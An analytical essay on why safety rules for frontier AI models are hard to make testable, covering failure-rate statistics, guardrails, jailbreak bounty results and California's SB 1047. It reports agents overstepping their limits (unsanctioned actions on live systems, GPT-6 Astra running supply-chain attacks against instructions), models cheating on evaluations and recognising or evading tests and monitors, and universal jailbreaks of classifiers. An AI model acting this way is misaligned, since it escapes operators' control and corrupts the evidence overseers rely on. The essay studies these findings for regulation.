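# Mandatory safety testing of frontier AI models and the problem of testable requirements

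## Why it is hard to write a testable safety rule for a generative model

Mandatory safety testing of AI legally requires the developers of the most capable AI models to show, before or after release, that a model is safe enough to use. Legislators and regulators in the United States, the European Union and China have written or proposed rules that move towards this requirement. To work as law, such a rule needs a test that a model can pass or fail. Engineers have tests like this for lifts and pressure vessels but have not agreed on one for AI models that write text, partly because of how those models work and partly because of how lawmakers have worded the rules.

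The American rules apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Lawmakers usually identify them by the computing power used in training. California's 2025 law SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. It defines a foundation model as one with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. That generality causes much of the difficulty in writing a testable rule. An engineer can specify what counts as failure for a brake because it has one job, but a model that can draft a contract, debug a program or explain a virus to a biology student has no single purpose that would define failure.

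### How a model generates text

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) gives the example of the word "encoded", which might consist of the tokens "en", "code" and "d". During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the training text as probable as possible.

A large language model is a mathematical function. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a map from a sequence of tokens to the probability, for each token in the vocabulary, that it comes next. To produce an answer, the software computes these probabilities for the user's prompt, picks one token at random in proportion to them, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. It stops at an end marker or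 at a maximum length. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer.

The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on different runs, which makes the system non-deterministic. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. Raising it makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen, while at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token. The setting matters for safety. When Nazeri and colleagues repeatedly sampled one model's answers to one prompt, they saw no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0.

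### Guardrails

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop a model from producing harmful output or taking harmful action. The most basic is refusal training, in which developers further train the model to decline certain requests. This training adjusts the same probabilities that the model uses to generate all its output, making a refusal likely and a harmful continuation unlikely. As Nazeri and colleagues point out, such training makes undesired answers less frequent but still leaves a small chance of them.

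Filters are separate from the model and check the prompt before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user. A filter can be a list of forbidden words, a second neural network that classifies text as harmful or harmless, or a human moderator. Only the word list is completely predictable, but it is also the least useful, since a recipe for a poison need not contain any word on the list. The classifier handles meaning better but misclassifies some text.

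Permission limits, which are enforced outside the model, matter most for agents, which are models that run code, send messages or spend money through other software. In *Grounded Inference*, a paper on software architecture, O'Neill (2026) stresses that a prompt only shifts the probabilities of the next token and is not a command. Instructing an agent never to delete files therefore makes deletion less likely, while giving it a user account without the right to delete files makes deletion impossible, provided that the administrator has set up the account correctly. O'Neill recommends wrapping the model in ordinary code that checks each output against a fixed format, allows a set number of retries and then halts.

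Developers stack these measures, a strategy that the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, Help Net Security's account of the report's 2026 edition, describes a typical stack as refusal training in the model, filters on inputs and outputs, and tracking tools after release. Stacking should lower the overall failure rate, but it is hard to calculate by how much, because an attack that gets past one layer may also be likely to get past the next. Someone therefore has to measure the stack as a whole.

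### Randomness, opacity and the number of possible inputs

Three separate properties of generative models make it hard to write a testable safety rule for them. People usually lump these together as randomness, which is probably the least important of the three.

A generative model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where random sampling is turned off. Horace He tested this in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

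The cause is arithmetic. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server processes requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds things up. Where two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference is enough to swap them, and from there the texts diverge. A user's answer can thus depend on how many strangers happen to be using the service at that moment. (A more common explanation, which O'Neill repeats, is that parallel parts of the chip finish in an unpredictable order. He's evidence is against it: the same matrix multiplication on the same chip came out identical 1,000 times in a row.)

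Engineers can fix this. When He replaced the routines with versions whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, the modified version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for the same approach in SGLang, a program for serving models. It also describes a seed setting that makes runs repeatable even above temperature zero. O'Neill's claim that exact reproducibility is practically infeasible at scale therefore looks too strong. Results can still change with the hardware or software version, however, and a company that sells access to a model can alter it without notice.

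If a regulator required every developer to make its models deterministic, inspectors could replay a reported failure exactly, but this would not prove the models safe. A deterministic model is in effect an enormous fixed table of prompts and answers, and nobody knows what most of the entries are. Dobriban notes that a model at temperature zero still has no built-in correctness. If anything, a deterministic model with a harmful answer to some prompt is worse on that prompt, since it gives that answer to everyone who uses the same wording. A random model can also come with some guarantees. If software removes a token from the list before each draw, the model still chooses at random but never produces that token.

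Opacity is a bigger obstacle. A programmer can often prove things about an ordinary program by reading it. A large model's behaviour comes from up to hundreds of billions of weights, and reading them does not reveal the rule they implement. Outsiders usually have only what Dobriban calls black-box access, which means they see only inputs and outputs. A law could give them more access, but even the developer, who has every weight, is not much better placed. According to Dobriban, researchers can so far rigorously analyse only individual components of such systems in isolation.

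A generative model also has too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens, and real prompts can be many thousands of tokens long. Testers can't even check every possible answer to a single prompt, because the number of answers also grows exponentially with their length. Nazeri and colleagues conclude that no one can in general compute the exact probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, so they compute bounds on it instead.

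Either of these last two properties would be manageable alone. A calculator's adding circuit accepts more pairs of numbers than anyone could try, but engineers can prove from its design that it adds correctly. A sealed box with ten buttons is opaque, but an inspector can press all ten. A frontier model is opaque and has too many inputs to try, so neither method works. Formal verification aims to provide proofs from the design, but so far only for much smaller networks or for the software around the model. The remaining option is to try some of the inputs and reason statistically about the rest.

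### Two kinds of guarantee

Let X be a set of inputs, and let F(x, y) equal 1 if answer y to input x counts as a failure and 0 if it does not. A deterministic guarantee then has this form:

> For every x in X, and every answer y that the system can give to x, F(x, y) = 0.

A single counterexample refutes a guarantee that a model will never fail in a particular way on a given set of prompts. The guarantee's value depends on which prompts and which failure it covers. A filter that blocks any answer containing a word on a list comes with a perfect deterministic guarantee over all possible prompts, but it rules out only answers containing those words, and an answer can help someone build a weapon without using any of them.

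A statistical guarantee needs one more ingredient, a distribution D, which describes how often each input turns up. The failure rate is the probability that F(x, y) = 1 when a tester draws x from D and lets the system answer. The guarantee reads:

> With confidence 1 − α, the failure rate on D is at most p.

*CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying AI control policies, distinguishes the confidence level, which deals with statistical uncertainty, from the threshold p, which expresses how much risk someone will tolerate in deployment. The two are easy to confuse, and a phrase like "95% safe" could refer to either. More testing can support a higher confidence level or a lower p, but it cannot determine which p a legislature should accept.

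A 95% upper confidence bound on a model's failure rate comes from a procedure that, if the whole test were repeated many times, would give a figure at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that the model has a 95% chance of being safe. Calculating that chance would require an estimate, made before the test, of how likely the model was to be safe.

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed eighteen senior software practitioners and found both approaches in use. Some organisations base their trust on statistics, others on containment, meaning an architecture that restricts what the AI can reach. They also report a view from earlier research that nobody can assure a system with sampled outputs in the yes-or-no terms of classical safety engineering. That seems right for the content of the answers, but it is too pessimistic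 about what a contained system can reach, as the example of the account without delete rights shows.

### What a testable requirement has to fix

A rule-writer who settles for a statistical guarantee has several blanks to fill in, and each can change the verdict on the same model.

A testable rule has to define what counts as a failure and whether to count failures per prompt or per response, because both choices can change the measured rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) counts any reply not labeled "safe and coherent" as a failure, which includes gibberish as well as dangerous instructions. A rule that counted only harmful replies could give a lower rate on the same transcripts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) takes an example of the second choice from Anthropic's documentation for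 Claude 2. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts, about 1.2%, drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the company had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual responses, and the failure rate per response can't be calculated from what Anthropic published.

The rule must next define the operational domain, the set of inputs and conditions of use that the claim covers. A failure rate for English-language customer service does not show how often a coding agent with access to a company's servers will fail. For a statistical claim, the rule must also specify D, because a list of permitted uses does not specify how often each occurs. The rule must then set the pass mark p and the confidence.

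Last, the rule has to name who runs the test and which test harness they use, meaning the software, tools and settings. Kaur argues that a harm rate is not a property of the model, because it also depends on the method of provoking harm, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling plan. Changing any of these changes the rate, even when the model stays the same. A pass mark of 0.1% therefore doesn't determine whether a model passes unless the rule also specifies the harness.

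The choice of tester matters for a similar reason, because an incompetent attacker's failure to break a model is weak evidence that the model is hard to break. Kaur proposes a positive control, in which testers first try their method on a model known to have the dangerous capability and report how often they bring it out. In Kaur's illustration, a method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attack campaign using that method provides as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 harmless answers to a fixed list of prompts would when the suspected harm rate is one in a thousand. If a method succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence of safety.

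### What 3,000 clean trials can support

Suppose the rule has fixed all this, and a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%; any higher rate would have made a clean run less likely still. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

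Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The exact version is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson bound, which also handles tests with some failures. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper about detecting AI-written text, calculates that an exact bound below 0.1% requires 2,995 trials without a failure.

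So 3,000 clean trials support only the claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. At that rate, 100 million requests in service would produce 100,000 failures. The test doesn't rule out that many, though the actual number could be lower.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures this still allows in 100 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
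| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

How much this matters depends on the harm. A bound of 1% may be quite informative for rude or mildly unsuitable answers. Kaur disputes the view that safety benchmarks are worthless, since a model that really fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing all 299 prompts in a test. A clean run is much less reassuring for rare and catastrophic harms. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would get through AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 harmful requests, without a failure 59% of the time. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. One driver-assistance engineer whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed aims for a failure rate of 10^-8 per hour. Hours and requests are different units, but demonstrating a comparable rate per request would take about 300 million clean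 trials.

A zero-failure test can also reject good models. A model that fails 0.05% of the time, half the rate a 0.1% pass mark allows, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. The rule could allow one failure, but the test would then need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim. Retakes make the test too easy to pass. A model that fails exactly 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-trial test, so a developer who can take it twenty times has a 64% chance of passing at least once. The calculation holds only if the tester fixes the number of trials beforehand and reports every attempt. A tester who wants to decide when to stop based on the results needs a different formula.

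These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Test prompts rarely are, because writers tend to produce them in families from a common template. Kaur applies the standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 880 independent ones. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeating that prompt 3,000 times amounts to one trial.

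The other assumption, that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, is shakier. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This shows only that the test prompts differ from ordinary traffic. They could still be close to what attackers send, and no public collection of real attacks is large enough to check. Attackers also search for an input that works rather than drawing inputs at random, and once one of them posts it online, an input that was negligibly rare in D can become common overnight. The bound from an earlier test then no longer applies to the current failure rate.

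The model's own behaviour can also make test results differ from results in real use. Some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to the press release for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, carried in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Even a test with perfectly realistic questions can give the wrong rate for such a model if something else about the setting reveals that it is a test.

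### Vague rules and non-deterministic systems

The statistics above don't help when a rule doesn't specify what counts as compliance. SB 53, for example, forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and exempts statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". A statement on a company's website has the same words for every reader on every visit, but two lawyers can still disagree about whether it was reasonable, and no experiment can settle their disagreement.

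Now suppose a rule of the opposite kind requires a chatbot running at temperature 1 to answer 3,000 prompts, drawn at random from a sealed collection, without producing any of 500 listed phrases. Any two inspectors who look at the same transcript will agree on whether the chatbot passed. But the same chatbot may pass one day and fail the next, because both its answers and the prompts drawn vary.

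The two problems also need separate remedies. If a legislature replaced "reasonable" with a number, the chatbot's answers would still vary just as much. A developer could make every answer repeatable by installing He's routines, but a court would still have to work out what "reasonable" requires.

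## How guardrails perform when they are measured

Anthropic has published figures on attacks, refusals and cost for one guardrail, its Constitutional Classifiers. These filters read the traffic to and from Claude, Anthropic's model, and block exchanges that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules called a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude's users, or about 19 more refusals, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

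### Attacks on Anthropic's classifiers

The first design had one filter for prompts and another for answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, attacked it and found that it missed some exchanges in which neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful by itself. Their replacement checks the prompt and answer together. In the final version, a probe, which is a detector that uses very little compute, monitors the model's internal activity as the model writes and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

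To compare the designs, the team offered bounties to red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The red-teamers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the guardrail on a range of forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer to the eight target questions against a list of criteria, and an answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an unguarded model's answer. An attack that drew harmful answers to more than five questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability".

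| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

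The cost saving is large and hard to dispute. How much the refusal rate improved depends on which design it is compared with. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own rebuilt copy of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, and two of the intermediate designs refused fewer than the final one. Some of the refused requests may have warranted refusal, so the rate of wrongful refusals is at most 0.05%.

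The last row rests on a single discovery, so it is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. If the oldest and newest systems were equally easy to break, a split at least this favourable to the new one would still occur about 15% of the time, even if every attempt were independent. The team also changed the questions and bounties during testing, and the classifiers guarded different Claude models.

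A regulator could easily have set a pass mark for refusals. A month of real traffic supplies both the distribution and an enormous sample, and a limit of, say, 0.1% would have a clear meaning. But that would be a pass mark for usefulness. For robustness, the verdict depends on the threshold the regulator chooses. The final version fails a rule that allows no attack to succeed on more than five of the eight questions, but passes one that allows no attack to succeed on all eight, since nobody in the programme found an attack that did.

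Measured performance also depends on who attacks. No red-teamer in the bounty programme found an attack that worked on all eight questions against the two-classifier design. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. If a law had accepted the bounty results, the system would have passed even though better attackers could break it.

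A regulator might prefer to replay recorded attacks, which takes little effort and gives every developer the same test. Cunningham and colleagues replayed about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, and about 1.4% of attacks got past their best probe. But people devised those attacks against other defences, and a developer who has the file can tune a filter to it. The team did something similar when it combined classifiers, choosing the weight of each to minimise successful attacks on the test set. That is reasonable in research, but it would make the score useless as evidence in a licensing decision.

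### Why a per-attempt rate misleads

One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts sounds negligible. An attacker needs only one success, however, and can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

> 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a guardrail fails on 0.1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. The chance passes 50% at the 693rd attempt.

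| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A thousand attempts would take one person only about nine hours at the pace of the red-teamers who attacked Anthropic's final version. They made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour. Software would need much less time.

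The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Real attempts may not be, so the chance of success can be higher or lower than the formula gives. Resending the same prompt to a deterministic model achieves nothing, and retrying helps less when the failures are concentrated in a few requests. Suppose one request in a thousand always gets through and the other 999 never do. The average failure rate is still 0.1%, but an attacker who wants one particular answer and always asks for it the same way has a 0.1% chance however often he tries. A provider can also limit the number of attempts by closing an account after fifty suspicious requests.

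However, each refusal helps attackers work out what the filter blocks, so their five-hundredth attempt may be far more likely to succeed than their first.

A rule can mostly avoid assuming that attempts are independent by counting campaigns instead of attempts. Suppose a legislature wants an attacker with 1,000 tries to have at most a 1% chance of success. If attempts were independent, that would require a per-attempt failure rate of about 0.001%, and by the 3/n rule a tester would need around 300,000 attempts without a success to support it. The tester could instead divide the same number of attempts into 300 campaigns of 1,000 and see whether any campaign succeeds. Attempts within a campaign would not have to be independent, so attackers could learn as they go. The campaigns would still have to be independent of each other, which would require about 300 fresh attackers. The expense may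 explain why professional safeguard testers tend to report how long it took them to break in.

### Measuring the effort to break in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since 2023, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The expert time needed to find them was rising, however, for some models and categories of request. In one example from the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase.

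Results vary a lot around these averages. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this testing, reported that developers had concentrated on a subset of misuse, and that testers needed only about 10 minutes to get past the guardrails for some other kinds of request. For the latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours depending on the provider. A model can therefore look very robust in its developer's documentation and still produce toxic text for the first person who tries to elicit it.

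*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, describes a July test of four leading models under identical conditions. The test measured what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The guardrails of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300.

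This is the nearest that research on jailbreaks comes to a usable pass mark. Manufacturers sell safes rated by how many minutes they resist a skilled attacker with specified tools, and people accept these ratings even though every safe can eventually be opened. A regulator could similarly require a model to withstand a named panel of testers searching for a universal jailbreak for 100 hours, or with a budget of $10,000. It would have to set a separate mark for each kind of harm, because AISI's testers found variation between them.

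The comparison with safes fails in two ways. A burglar has to drill each safe separately, but once someone finds a universal jailbreak, others can copy it without repeating the work. Jailbreaking tools also improve suddenly. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A rating in expert hours from January might have meant little by March, even for a model whose developer had changed nothing, so the rating would need an expiry date.

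### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network

Besides jailbreak tests, which deal with people who misuse a model, AISI tests whether agents stay within their instructions when nobody is trying to misuse them. It encountered this problem itself in 2026, when it ran one cyber security challenge 122 times with several models. AISI found that in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled.

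In September AISI reported on a pre-release test of whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack software outside the scope of its task during a security exercise. The test ran in a simulation with no connection to live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting harmful code in software that others would install, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally completed a full attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

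Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The older models never asked. A stricter scorer might not count an attack after such a reply as disobedience, and a more lenient one might give Astra credit for asking.

AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this behaviour, so 29.2% is closer to a measure of how much the other guardrails have to block than to the failure rate of the product that customers use. A regulator would want both numbers, because a classifier that stops 99% of attacks lets more through when the underlying model attempts them more often.

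The outcome is easy to score, because the attack either reaches its target or doesn't, so a pass mark is possible in principle. But OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that misaligned outcomes on an internal OpenAI benchmark for computer use fell from 18.8% with Sol to 3.4% with Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in another OpenAI exercise, which simulated ordinary deployment, Astra drew 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks and Sol drew 73. Astra did draw more flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate restrictions overall.

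Both sets of results may well be right, since a model can behave better across ordinary tasks and worse in one demanding scenario. But if a regulator set the limit at 10%, Sol would pass AISI's test and fail OpenAI's benchmark, and Astra would do the reverse. More testing won't settle which situation the law should cover, so someone has to decide that beforehand.

### How much the test changes the score

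Prompt format alone can move a safety score by several points. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 160 dangerous requests from AIR-Bench, a test set based on government regulations and company policies. They wrote each request in 20 formats that kept the harmful content and changed only things like the framing sentence, punctuation or capital letters. Another model judged the 35,200 responses. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5% between the best and worst format, and for Mixtral 8x7B the range was 20%.

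Levy and Perl (2026) read too much into this result in *Bounding the Black Box*, a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically. They write that "leading" language models shift between refusing and complying at rates of 5–20%. The models tested were mostly small open ones, none larger than 70 billion parameters, and the percentages are the spread of each model's total score, not how often individual requests flip. Flips could be more common, since those in opposite directions cancel out in the total. Some of the spread may also be chance. If a model were equally likely to refuse or comply on just 16 of the 160 requests, its score would typically range over nearly 5 points across 20 runs even if the format made no difference, though that is too little to explain a spread of 20.

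Whatever causes scores to vary across formats, a developer who can choose the format can pick the one on which the model does best. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that regulators should stop using benchmarks to approve models and instead classify applications by risk, with a human in the loop for the dangerous ones. They contrast benchmarks with crash tests. Engineers expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand one at 60 because they have a physical theory of crashes, and nobody has a comparable theory of language models. The contrast is a good one, but the experiment supports a weaker conclusion. The variation is a reason to test in many formats and base the pass mark on the average or worst score. Extra formats don't help with inputs that no one thought to test, which is where the point about the missing theory applies.

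The test harness can matter far more than the wording. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle benchmarks for AI, scored it at 62.7% on its standard harness and 99.9% on one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. This test measured ability, not safety, but a rule that imposes duties on models above some level of ability would need such a score. If the threshold were 80%, the rule would apply to Astra only if regulators used the second harness.

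Time limits have a similar effect. AISI has found that raising the cap on the computing an agent may use changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast frontier AI seems to advance. In December 2026, AISI published a test in which models tried to break into a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, with safeguards disabled, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours. Had AISI stopped every run after 36 hours, it would have recorded at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures.

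That test also contained a mistake. AISI intended the models to compromise the outer machines before reaching the protected ones, but a misconfigured router let them skip that step. AISI disclosed the error, and the result remains impressive, but a company that had lost a licence over that result would have appealed.

Results also depend on how evaluators score cheating. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Its figure for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. Neither way of counting is obviously wrong. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but its ability to get round the rules may be more worrying. AISI also found cheating in all of its own cyber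 capability evaluations.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems with quantitative tests, argues that benchmarks need the same scrutiny as the models they measure, and points out that the EU's AI Act already relies on benchmarks in several key provisions. Besides the harness, a rule with a pass mark would have to specify the time limit, the prompt formats, how cheating is treated and what happens if the test turns out to be faulty. But if the rule specifies everything, developers can train for the test.

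### Evaluation awareness

Testers control all of these choices but not evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models, found that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

The 20.6% recognition rate from OpenAI and Apollo would rarely change a verdict if recognition were spread evenly over the tests. At that rate, a model that behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise fails 1% of the time would have a measured failure rate of about 0.8%. To get under a limit of 0.1%, it would have to recognise more than 90% of tests. However, recognition is probably concentrated in the most contrived tests, and tests for catastrophic behaviour are usually contrived because nobody can stage a real catastrophe. Researchers also tend to look for awareness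 in the model's written reasoning, and would miss any that it doesn't write down.

More recent findings suggest that it will get harder to hide from models that they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred its human operator's identity and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI found that Astra could recognise when it was being observed and change its explanations accordingly. OpenAI adds that its findings on evading monitors come largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade them.

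OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on what the company calls metagaming, which includes a model reasoning about how someone will grade or reward it. In an update six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make it look more dangerous than it is. AISI named this awareness as the main limitation of its September simulation, since Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were artificial. A model may behave better if it expects to be graded, but it may also attack targets more readily if it concludes they are fictional, in which case 29.2% is too high. Agents attacked real organisations in earlier runs, which is a reason not to assume that models would spare real targets, but AISI said only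 that it was "possible" that Astra would attempt the same outside a simulation. A regulator that doesn't know the direction of the error can't correct for it by making the pass mark stricter.

### The case for testing anyway

An imperfect test can still expose a failure, and a failure is much harder to dismiss than a success. If a red-teamer gets detailed weapons advice from a guarded model, the guardrail has failed, and it matters little whether the test prompts were representative. Anthropic replaced its older classifiers after its testers broke them. AISI recorded Astra's attacks before the public could use the model. Even a model that behaves well when a prompt looks like a test will sometimes fail one.

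Tests can also rank systems without measuring any of them accurately. FAR.AI's dollar figures would surely change with different attackers, but under the same conditions two models were cheap to break and two others resisted attack, and a buyer or regulator can use that comparison. The conflicting results on Astra and Sol limit this argument, because a ranking for one harm and setting may reverse in another.

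Every system covered by AISI's December 2025 report had a known universal jailbreak, so a law that banned models with one would have banned them all. A law therefore has to tolerate some failures. It can set the limit by how much effort an attack must take, as in the example of the safes, or by comparison with other developers. FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards is of the second kind and lists only defences that some developers already run in production. An inspector could check for these without estimating any failure rate. The standard would raise the weakest developers to the level of their peers, but it would not show that the peers' safeguards are good enough.

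OpenAI's *Path to Astra* requires that safeguards "robustly prevent" malicious actors from using the company's model to carry out end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, but it doesn't set the number of attempts, hours or dollars a safeguard must withstand to count as robust.

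## Reasonable care: California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

A legislature that can't specify how safe a model must be can instead require its developer to take reasonable care. California's legislature tried this with SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and some modified versions of them. It dealt only with "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill did not set a number for "mass casualties".

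### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before releasing a model, to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and "take reasonable care" to put appropriate safeguards in place. A separate clause would have banned release if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm.

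Reasonable care is a test of the developer's conduct, while unreasonable risk is a test of the model. A developer could therefore take every sensible precaution and still end up with a model too dangerous to release, or be careless and produce a safe one by luck. Neither test required a model that never fails, so the non-determinism of language models did not prevent compliance. An earlier draft came closer to requiring certainty. It exempted developers from some duties if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that their model had a hazardous capability, which no finite set of tests can do. As the California Legislature's marked-up text shows, an amendment softened this to providing "reasonable assurance", and the final bill has neither phrase.

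The bill also required a written safety and security protocol that included a testing procedure. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. If a protocol required 500 hours of expert attack before release, for example, an auditor could check the time sheets. But following the protocol would not have settled whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A court would also have considered the protocol's quality, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The bill made all these considerations "relevant but not conclusive".

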